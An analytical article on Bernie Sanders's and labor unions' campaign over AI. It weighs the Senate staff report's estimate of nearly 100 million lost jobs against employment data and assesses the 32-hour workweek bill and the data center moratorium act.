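# Bernie Sanders and the labor unions on AI, job loss and data centers

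## Who is pressing Democrats on AI, and what is their argument?

Since 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has campaigned for Congress to decide how companies may use artificial intelligence (AI) and who profits from it. Many American labor unions press the Democratic Party on the same subject, mostly because they expect AI to take away their members' jobs or bargaining power. "Labor wing" is a convenient but loose name for this side of the party, because Sanders is neither a union official nor a Democrat, the unions answer to their own members, and he and the unions sometimes want different things.

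### Sanders, his committee and the unions

Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, so he counts toward their numbers in the Senate and holds committee posts through them, but he is free to oppose the party's leaders. In November 2026 he announced that he would not back Chuck Schumer as Democratic leader in the new Congress, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says he won't support Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026).

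Sanders's base is the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). In 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate, he was its ranking member, the committee's senior minority senator. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Sanders now intends to take back the chair, which he last held two years ago, as Robinson reported in *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair* (2026). As chair, he could call hearings and choose their subjects, but he would not control all of his AI agenda. His bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, went to the Commerce Committee in September and has not advanced since, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

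Much of Sanders's economic case comes from one report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* ("the staff report"), published in October 2025 by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, the aides who work for the party out of power. Sanders directed them to study what AI could do to workers. Such a report needs no committee vote or Republican agreement and has no legal force, so it is best read as a senator's researched case rather than a finding of Congress.

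The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of US unions, with construction, teaching, service and media unions among its members. Each union elects its own officers and bargains for its own workers, and their interests in AI differ. Electricians gain work when companies build data centers, which are buildings full of computers. The largest data centers train and run AI models, which writers and call-center workers may see as competition. The federation has to speak for all of these workers, while Sanders has no such membership to keep united. In April 2026, he and the leaders of several major unions jointly warned about the risks to workers, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Late that year, the AFL-CIO backed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law to speed up federal permits. Sanders voted against advancing it.

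### What Sanders has said, 2025 to 2026

Sanders made his first prominent statements on AI in mid-2025. The Singju Post's *The Joe Rogan Experience with Bernie Sanders* (2025) dates his appearance on Rogan's podcast to June 24. He argued there that employers whose workers produce more with AI should cut the workweek to 32 hours instead of dismissing people. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) noted that he had already introduced a bill for a 32-hour week the year before.

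A short interview from about the same time, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, covers nearly every theme of the later campaign: lost jobs, loneliness among people who talk to chatbots all day, and the fear that humans could lose control of the technology. Sanders acknowledged that some of the people he consulted expected massive job losses while others expected new jobs to replace the old ones, as after earlier inventions, but he sided with the first group.

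On October 6, 2025, Sanders released the staff report, with its estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. The same day, he made the case to Fox News readers in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*. He began by supporting the return of manufacturing, which many of them also wanted, but warned that new factories would do little for workers if robots filled them. He offered five remedies: a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, worker-elected board members, stock for employees, more employee-owned firms and a tax on robots. All five concern who gets the gains from AI, and none would have stopped a company from building it.

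That changed the following month, when Sanders asked in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, whether a few very rich men should direct the technology at all. He also raised privacy, robot soldiers and human control of the planet. On December 16 he endorsed a national moratorium on data center construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). He said in a video that a halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up". His stated reasons included jobs and children's development, but he did not mention the climate.

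In a Senate speech on February 25, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) promised a bill to this effect and rejected the idea that the United States must race China. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Moratorium Act in March. That spring, in the Wall Street Journal piece *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he blamed Congress's inaction on more than $185 million in political spending by the AI industry. By August he was stressing, on The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, that the opponents of data centers included conservatives and moderates as well as progressives.

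Sanders made two further proposals in 2026 that are in tension with each other. In June he introduced a bill for public ownership, which his Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, presented as a way for the public to share in wealth built on a public resource. Gioino puts the proposed payment at $1,000 a year for each American. In August, Common Dreams reported, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development and threatening Senate action if they refused. The fund would pay out more if AI companies prosper, and a pause would hold them back, so the proposals are compatible only if the pause is temporary or the fund is a fallback.

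Sanders's bill with Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came in September. On December 2 he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", though only a president can formally declare one, and no vote followed. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described the speech as a turn toward human survival as the central theme. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He still made the economic argument in the speech, but it no longer came first.

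### The argument, step by step

The economic argument starts from the claim that owners and executives received the gains from fifty years of rising productivity. According to the staff report, American workers produce 150% more per hour than they did in 1973, but the average worker's weekly pay, adjusted for inflation, has fallen by nearly $30. Corporate profits rose by more than 370% over the same period.

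The staff's two main explanations are the decline of unions, from more than 34% of workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024, and automation. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative losses of workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. That finding concerns which workers fell behind other workers and does not show how income was divided between workers and owners, so it supports the argument less directly than its place in the report suggests.

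In *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, from his Senate office, Sanders attributes the push for AI to "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades", and he named Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. His argument works better as a claim that the class of people who own large companies took most of the earlier gains, and that people in that position now own the AI. It cannot be literally true that these same men have rigged the economy since 1973, because Zuckerberg had not been born then and Bezos founded Amazon only in 1994.

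From there Sanders concludes that AI will widen the gap unless Congress changes the rules. Most obviously, a company could replace workers with machines and keep the savings. An employer could also use the threat of replacement to push down wages without dismissing anyone. In Gizmodo, Sanders imagined the employer's message as "Take a cut or we replace you". He compares this to the way employers used trade policy in the 1970s. *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, his second Fox News article, extended the comparison to the trade deals of the 1990s, whose backers had also promised new jobs and higher wages.

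I think the threat mechanism is the stronger of the two, if only because it requires employers to be able to make a credible threat to automate, and doesn't depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. But neither mechanism makes the outcome certain. Sanders told Gizmodo that AI is "neither good nor bad", and his staff write that nothing about its effects is inevitable. If falling union membership and trade policy explain most of the past gap, labor law might do more to close the next one than restrictions on AI would.

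### Did workers miss out on the gains?

This argument relies heavily on the $30 figure, which depends on several choices. The staff took it from federal data on the average weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up roughly four in five private-sector employees. The group excludes managers, supervisors and government workers. The figure is a mean, so it does not describe the worker in the middle. The staff name no price index, but they probably used the Consumer Price Index (CPI), since the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a version of it to adjust the same series.

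Thirty dollars is about 3% of the average weekly wage, which was a little above $1,000 in 2025. The staff compared it with output per hour, but the average working week for this group shrank from about 37 paid hours in 1973 to about 34 in 2025, partly because more of them work part-time. Their real hourly pay therefore rose by 5% or 6%, with the same adjustment for inflation. The shorter week is a loss only for workers who wanted more hours.

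The choice of price index matters more. The main alternative to the CPI, the price index for personal consumption expenditures, accounts more fully for shoppers switching to cheaper goods and has risen a few tenths of a percentage point a year more slowly. A difference of three tenths compounds to about 17% over 52 years, enough to turn the fall in weekly pay into a rise of more than 10% and the small rise in hourly pay into one of more than 20%.

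Other choices have the same effect. Weekly earnings leave out what employers spend on health insurance and pensions, and benefits have grown as a share of compensation since 1973. The starting year is also close to a peak. Real pay for this group fell until the mid-1990s and has mostly risen since. The profit figure is a national total, and private employment has more than doubled since 1973, so a 370% rise in total profits means that profits per worker have a little more than doubled.

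Defenders of the claim can accept all of this and still have a case. Even with the slower price index and benefits included, ordinary workers' hourly compensation has risen by between a quarter and a half, while output per hour has risen by 150%. Critics cite the average pay of all employees, counting benefits and adjusting for the prices of what businesses sell. That average has kept much closer to productivity, but it includes chief executives and other top earners, whose growing share is what Sanders is complaining about.

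Defenders also point to the cost of necessities. According to the staff, rent outpaced general inflation by 55% over 25 years, child care by 69% and college by 115%. The CPI already includes these prices, so holding them against the $30 figure would count them twice, but they hurt families who spend a larger share of their income on them than average.

The staff also cite a more relevant estimate from the RAND Corporation, that the bottom 90% of Americans would have earned a cumulative $79 trillion more had the income distribution of 1975 persisted. The staff overstate this finding when they call the money wealth "redistributed" to the top 1%. The estimate compares actual incomes with hypothetical ones, and it assumes the economy would have grown just as much if incomes had been more evenly spread.

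The claim that pay fell is therefore fragile, and the claim that almost all the gains went to the top is too strong. But there is good evidence that ordinary pay grew much more slowly than productivity, which is enough for Sanders's argument.

### The case for building more

Other Democrats worry mainly that the country builds too little. They include supporters of "abundance", the view that the party should make it easier to build housing, energy and technology, and Democrats who work closely with AI companies. Both groups expect data centers to bring investment and growth, and new power plants and transmission lines to make electricity cheaper. They think halting construction would leave less for workers to share, whatever rules Congress wrote for sharing it.

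## Could AI eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years?

Nobody can rule out losses that large, but the estimate gives little reason to expect them. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff asked a language model which tasks machines could take over, then treated the answers as a count of lost jobs. So far total employment has held up, though AI may well be making it harder for young people to get hired in some occupations.

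### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started with O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that lists the tasks in each occupation. They found 15,638 detailed tasks across 774 occupations. O*NET classes 11,905 of these tasks as core to the job and the rest as supplemental.

They then had GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, rate whether AI could automate each task within the next ten years. The four possible ratings were that AI could automate none of the task, all of it with a human supervising, part of it, or all of it on its own. "AI" included robots and other machines as well as chatbots.

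The staff combined the ratings into one score per occupation, counting core tasks double. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 employment figure for the occupation, and added up the results to get a total of 97 million.

Fast food and counter workers top the list, with 3,310,372 jobs lost, or 89%. These figures imply a workforce of about 3.7 million, of whom about 400,000 would keep their jobs.

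The 97 million figure is about 58% of the 168 million US jobs in 2023, the starting year of the Bureau's employment projections. The staff do not name the series they used, but their figures for nurses, truck drivers and accountants fit this one. The share would be 64% using the Bureau's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed and has a total of about 152 million jobs. The Bureau projected a net gain of nearly 7 million jobs by 2033, starting from the 168 million.

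The estimate depends heavily on how the staff turned scores into percentages, and they do not give the rule in the report. In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, AI might fully automate two, partly automate six and leave two untouched. If a partly automated task counts as half, the estimate would have 50% of the workers losing their jobs. If it counts as a quarter, the figure is 35%, and if only fully automated tasks count, it is 20%. The staff also do not publish the individual ratings or the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 97 million comes from tasks that would still need a person.

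The estimate also seems to count some jobs twice. The staff list home health aides (1,574,601 jobs lost, or 40%) separately from personal care aides (973,098, or 25%), and each pair of numbers implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. But the Bureau publishes a single employment figure, about 4 million, for the two occupations combined. The staff appear to have used that figure for each occupation, which would add between 1 million and 1.6 million to the total. That is small next to 97 million, but the same error could have occurred wherever O*NET divides occupations more finely than the Bureau does.

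### Why an exposed job is not a lost job

Economists distinguish exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, from displacement, the loss of jobs because a technology does the work. The staff's ratings measure exposure, but the staff report the result as displacement.

The staff say they built on *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without loss of quality. The staff cite its finding that 46% of jobs could eventually have more than half of their tasks affected. But the paper does not predict whether employers would adopt the technology, or whom they would dismiss if they did. A lawyer whose job is exposed because AI can halve the time needed to draft contracts might lose that job or take on twice as many clients.

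JPMorganChase, one of the staff's own examples, shows how demand affects job losses. The bank expects its operations staff to shrink by about 10% over five years while its business grows by more than 25%, so each employee would handle roughly 40% more work. Without the growth, the same productivity gain would let the bank cut about 28% of those jobs. Not every business can grow like this, since people will not eat 40% more burgers, for example, because the price falls.

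Cost matters too, especially for physical work. About half of the 32 million losses in the staff's table of the 20 hardest-hit occupations are in jobs done largely by hand or in person, such as stocking shelves, cleaning buildings and nursing. To replace these workers, employers would need robots rather than better chatbots. The robots would have to do the work reliably for less than the workers' wages, and employers would have to buy and install millions of them within the decade.

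AI could also create jobs that do not exist yet. Past technologies eliminated whole occupations while total employment rose. The staff anticipate this reply and cite research that found automation removed work faster than new tasks replaced it from 1987 to 2016. But US payrolls still grew by about 40 million over those years, which weakens that evidence. The staff's better argument is that AI might take the new jobs as well. A laid-off factory worker cannot retrain as a programmer if AI is doing the programming. If AI could learn new kinds of work as fast as employers invented them, the history of earlier machines would be a poor guide to its effect on jobs.

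### What a language model can add

GPT-4.1 was trained on text written up to about the middle of 2024, so its ratings largely reflect what people had already written about automation, including forecasts like those the staff quote elsewhere in the report. It had no special knowledge of the next ten years. Figures such as 3,310,372 are more precise than the method can justify.

The large number of tasks does not help much either. If the model overestimates what robots can do, it will make the same error on thousands of tasks, and adding them up will not cancel it. Eloundou and colleagues also had a model rate tasks, but they compared its ratings with those of people. The staff do not report making such a comparison.

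Ratings like these are more useful for ranking occupations. A model may be wrong about how many accountants will lose their jobs but right that they are more exposed than roofers. Economists at Stanford use GPT-4's ratings this way, sorting occupations into groups by exposure before looking at what happened to employment in each.

The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it describes one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. The number spread more widely than these caveats. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* mentioned that the analysis came from ChatGPT but left out the warning about uncertainty. It also quoted an article Sanders published the same day, in which he wrote that AI and robotics "will allow corporate America to wipe out tens of millions"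 of jobs.

### The forecasts the staff cite

The staff quote executives and banks to show that others also warn of large job losses. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that half of all US white-collar jobs could disappear within a decade. Elon Musk said that "probably none of us will have a job".

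People who build AI know more than most about what it will soon do, though not necessarily about how quickly hospitals or insurers will reorganize around it. They also have a commercial reason to describe their product as powerful enough to replace workers. That does not make them insincere, since warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment is at least specific enough to test. It would mean roughly 17 million to 34 million people out of work, which is terrible but far fewer than 97 million. Eighteen months later the rate was 4%, though the forecast runs to 2030.

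The staff are careless with some of the other forecasts. Goldman Sachs economists wrote that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation, and they expected it to assist most of the exposed workers rather than replace them. The staff report this as a prediction that 300 million jobs would be lost. They also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of employers planned to reduce their workforce because of AI, but leave out the Forum's projection, in the same publication, that the world would gain a net 78 million jobs by 2030.

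### What has happened to jobs so far

If 97 million jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, the country would lose about 800,000 a month before counting any new ones. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The month was weak, but the survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, and unemployment fell slightly.

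National totals could hide damage in particular occupations, so researchers compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by a team at the Budget Lab at Yale and published by Brookings, examines how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of Americans working in the jobs most at risk should have shrunk. The team found broad stability instead.

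Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reached a similar conclusion with data into 2026. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by slightly more, 0.85 points, in the least exposed fifth.

In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. Another study found that employment at firms adopting AI grew by 10% in two years, though growing firms may be more likely to buy new software.

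The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the groups at each age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

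The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it more as an aid. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or allowed for remote work and rising interest rates.

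But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. SIEPR also cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI is a more plausible cause of the declines from about 2024 onward, when the models were better and more companies used them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that their estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method once they adjusted for each firm's overall hiring.

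### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Other Democrats have tried to count job losses instead of forecasting them. Two months after the staff report, the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs* (2025) put the year's AI-related job cuts at 54,694. The number matches the running count kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give for cuts. The firm's total for the whole year was 54,836, according to its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

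The count has since risen steeply. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures. They cited it for 20,992 in November alone. Technology companies had dominated earlier announcements, but Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

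Even so, 142,393 cuts amount to less than one US job in a thousand, and American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share has grown partly because other cuts have fallen, above all in government.

The count can be too high or too low. It covers announced cuts, and CME Group notes in its guide to the figures that companies will carry out some of them over years or by not replacing people who leave. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they are making because they hired too many people during the pandemic or need cash for AI investments. But the count misses companies that stop recruiting graduates without announcing it, and reduced hiring is where the Stanford payroll data show the change.

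### Could the evidence understate what is coming?

All of these studies describe the past. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.1, so new ratings might well show that AI can do more tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks, and models have improved considerably since. Payroll data to June 2026 mostly reflect weaker systems, which many employers were still learning to use.

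Big technologies also tend to take years to change how companies work. Firms bought personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic gains became visible only in the late 1990s, after companies had retrained staff and reorganized around them. About 20% of American firms use AI, by the Census Bureau's relatively low estimate, and most of those use it narrowly. But job losses could come suddenly. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that earlier losses of routine jobs in the United States happened mostly during recessions, and the country has not had a recession since AI became widely useful.

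More capable AI could lower some of the obstacles to replacing workers, though it would not eliminate them. A company may find it too much trouble to reorganize a job around a tool that does half of it, but a system that does the whole job is easier to substitute for a person. This is a good reason to take the possibility of very large job losses seriously, but it doesn't support the figure of 97 million over any other large number.

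If AI were displacing workers more broadly, the payroll data would probably show experienced workers falling behind in AI-exposed occupations and more people losing their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of either up to June 2026.

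## What would a 32-hour week and a halt to data center construction do?

A 32-hour week at the same pay would give workers a share of AI's gains if output per hour rose by about a quarter, but would otherwise raise employers' costs. A halt to data center construction would probably slow American AI development, and there are less drastic remedies for people worried mainly about their electricity bills.

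### Ways to share the gains

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff listed the shorter week first among nine proposals. Large corporations would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. A public bank would provide more than $10 billion in loans and other help to workers who want to buy the companies they work for. A robot tax on large corporations would fund help for workers harmed by AI. The staff also want to more than double union membership, partly by making employers recognize a union once most workers have signed cards. The other proposals are paid family and medical leave, traditional pensions and a ban on stock buybacks.

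Some of these proposals would do more for people who keep their jobs than for people who lose them. If a company automates most of its work, the 20% of stock goes to whoever is still employed there. Sanders's later plan for a public wealth fund would avoid this problem by paying everyone. The board seats would give workers a say in automation plans, but shareholders' representatives would keep a majority and could outvote them.

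The staff's summary sets no rate for the robot tax and does not define a robot, so a tax collector would have to decide whether self-checkout machines and accounting software count. The best argument for the tax is that the present tax system favors machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. But the tax is in tension with the shorter week, because employers can afford shorter hours only if output per hour rises, and machines are the main way to raise it.

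### The 32-hour bill

Sanders introduced the *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2024, and he and Representative Mark Takano of California reintroduced it in September 2026. Federal law now entitles most hourly employees to time and a half after 40 hours a week. The bill would lower that threshold to 38 hours, then 36, 34 and finally 32, a year apart, though people could still work 40 hours. The first step would come at least 180 days after enactment, so the standard would reach 32 hours after three and a half years at the earliest. The new version keeps the two-hour steps, according to *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard* (Walker, 2026).

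Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. They could schedule four eight-hour days or five shorter ones without paying overtime, so the bill does not guarantee a three-day weekend, as Sataua (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*.

The 32-hour workweek bill covers only "nonexempt" employees, according to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Rep. Mark Takano's office. The law already entitles these workers to overtime, but most salaried managers and professionals are exempt. The bill would therefore do little for many of the accountants and software developers on the staff's list of hard-hit occupations, while cashiers and warehouse workers would gain more.

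Under the bill, an employer "may not reduce the total workweek compensation rate" or any benefit because of the shorter workweek. Walker takes this to mean that someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 keeps the same weekly pay. The clause does not require raises, and it seems to let employers offer new hires less.

The bill also does not settle which hourly rate the clause would require for someone who stays on 40 hours. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours makes $25 an hour, and the same pay for 32 hours comes to $31.25. If the higher rate applies, a 40-hour week would cost the employer $1,375. If the employer can keep the rate at $25 by never shortening the week, it would cost $1,100. That is only $100 more than a 32-hour week would cost, so most employers would probably keep the longer week.

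The AFL-CIO and several large unions have endorsed the 2026 version, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sanders's office. The House referred its bill to the Education and Workforce Committee on September 8, and FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026) lists no votes on it. The bill will expire with this Congress in January 2027. As chair of the Senate HELP Committee, Sanders could then hold a hearing on a new version, as he did in March 2024 with *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024).

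### What a shorter week would cost, and how many jobs it could save

Since $31.25 is 25% more than $25, workers would have to produce 25% more per hour to keep the labor cost of each unit the same. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* calls this the "100–80–100" model, in which workers do 100% of the work in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay.

Each two-hour step in the bill requires output per hour to rise by 5% or 6%. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year over the long run. At that rate, the 25% gain needed for a 32-hour week would take eleven years, and workers would have to take all of it as time off rather than higher pay. AI could speed this up. Sataua cites an estimate by the sociologist Juliet Schor that gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade. Schor is a leading advocate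 of the four-day week, but even her estimate is much slower than the bill's timetable.

Some work is hard to speed up. A hospital that needs a nurse at one post day and night has to fill 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each, or 5.25 working 32. Briscoe (2026) reported in *Senate bill aims to reduce work week to 32 hours* that critics warn of this kind of staff shortage and of the higher prices that would follow.

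The case for the shorter week is stronger where AI takes over part of the work. Suppose 100 employees work 40 hours each and AI takes over a fifth of the work. The employer could dismiss 20 people or, as Sanders wants, share the gains with workers by putting all 100 on 32 hours at the same weekly pay. Output is the same either way, so each remaining hour yields 25% more and the company's labor costs don't rise. But the company gives up the wages it would have saved by dismissing 20 people, and it still has to pay for the AI.

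The same remedy would do little against job losses on the scale of the staff report, whose 97 million jobs are about 58% of the total. If AI took over 58% of the work in this example, 1,680 hours would remain, enough for about 53 people working 32 hours each. The company would dismiss 47 people instead of 58, and it could keep all 100 only by cutting the week to less than 17 hours. The losses would also be uneven, and a customer service agent whose job disappears cannot take over the hours that nurses give up.

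### What the trials found

*The Results Are In* (2023), by Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, describes the largest British trial of a shorter week. From June to December 2022, 61 companies and nonprofits with about 2,900 employees cut working time while keeping full pay. Each chose its own arrangement and had two months of workshops and coaching beforehand. By the end, 71% of employees reported less burnout, 39% reported less stress, and the number of people leaving had fallen by 57%. Fifty-six of the organizations carried on with the shorter week. About a year later, 54 still had it and 31 had made it permanent, according to NYSSCPA (2024), New York's society of accountants.

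The financial results are harder to interpret. Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% during the trial, but British consumer prices rose by about 4% over those months, so revenue may have fallen slightly after inflation. Lewis and colleagues also report that revenue grew 35% compared with similar periods in earlier years. Those earlier periods probably include part of the pandemic, and the study had no comparison group of similar companies on a five-day week. The companies kept such different records that the researchers could not use a common measure of productivity, and between 44 and 51 of the 61 supplied data on performance.

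A study of 2,896 workers at 141 companies in six countries followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. It probably includes some of the same British companies, since several researchers worked on both studies. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, each company spent about eight weeks cutting wasted time, such as unnecessary meetings. Employees answered the same questions before the change and six months into it. They reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, and their well-being was still high after a year. More than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

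The study also included comparison companies that kept normal hours, though New Atlas pointed out that these were all American. The companies that shortened their week had volunteered, so they were probably better suited to it than most. Their employees may have exaggerated the benefits to keep the day off. The researchers did not analyze company-wide productivity, and they called for randomized trials.

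Two other limits of the trials matter more for Sanders's bill. Working hours fell by only about five a week on average, according to *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025). To keep total output the same, a cut from 40 hours to 35 requires 14% more output per hour, while a cut to 32 requires 25%. Most of the participants were also professional firms and nonprofits, where people can save time by skipping meetings, while many of the workers the bill covers serve customers or move goods. The trials are good evidence that willing employers can shorten the week and be glad they did, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if Congress required a fast-food chain to do it.

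### What the Moratorium Act would stop

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, as S. 4214. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. This second test depends on the equipment, not its use, so it could cover a scientific supercomputer.

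Existing data centers could keep running, but nobody could upgrade them, start new ones or continue building unfinished ones. The ban on upgrades would presumably keep companies from installing newer chips in existing data centers.

The halt has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met all of these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
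- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies to prevent job displacement and to spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can reject a data center, and no government subsidizes it.
- The data center creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting the conditions, since no Congress can bind the next. The act would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. Construction now continues if Congress cannot agree on AI rules, but under the act it would stay halted. Because 41 senators could prolong the halt with a filibuster, AI companies would need a new law as much as their critics do.

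The bill is far from passing. It had no Senate cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), and LegiScan shows no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9442, in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Both bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Two aims in one bill

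The act is meant to slow AI down until there are safeguards and to protect the places where companies build data centers. Its text is mostly about the first aim. The findings open with ten examples of the danger. Nine concern AI itself, from job losses to human extinction, and the tenth concerns the size and electricity use of a Meta data center project in Louisiana.

Protecting residents from the effects of data centers and slowing AI are separate aims, and one can be met without the other. If Congress fully protected households from higher electricity bills, the halt would still continue until Congress had also dealt with AI safety and jobs. Moving a project from Virginia to Norway would satisfy the neighbors in Virginia without slowing AI.

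A construction halt would be easier to enforce than a limit on AI training, because inspectors can see a building, while a company can train a model in private. The act would also cap the American supply of computing power, and developers depend on getting more of it. But they could move existing computers from serving customers to training new models, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips, so it is uncertain how much the halt would slow progress. The federal review of AI products, which the act requires before the halt can be lifted, would address unsafe AI more directly.

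### Would construction move abroad, or China pull ahead?

To prevent relocation, the act would ban exports of American chips and other computing hardware to AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws now, so the ban would at first apply almost everywhere. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs. It would make moving abroad much harder for companies that rely on American chips, but it would also cost American chipmakers most of their foreign AI sales. It would not affect chips that are already overseas.

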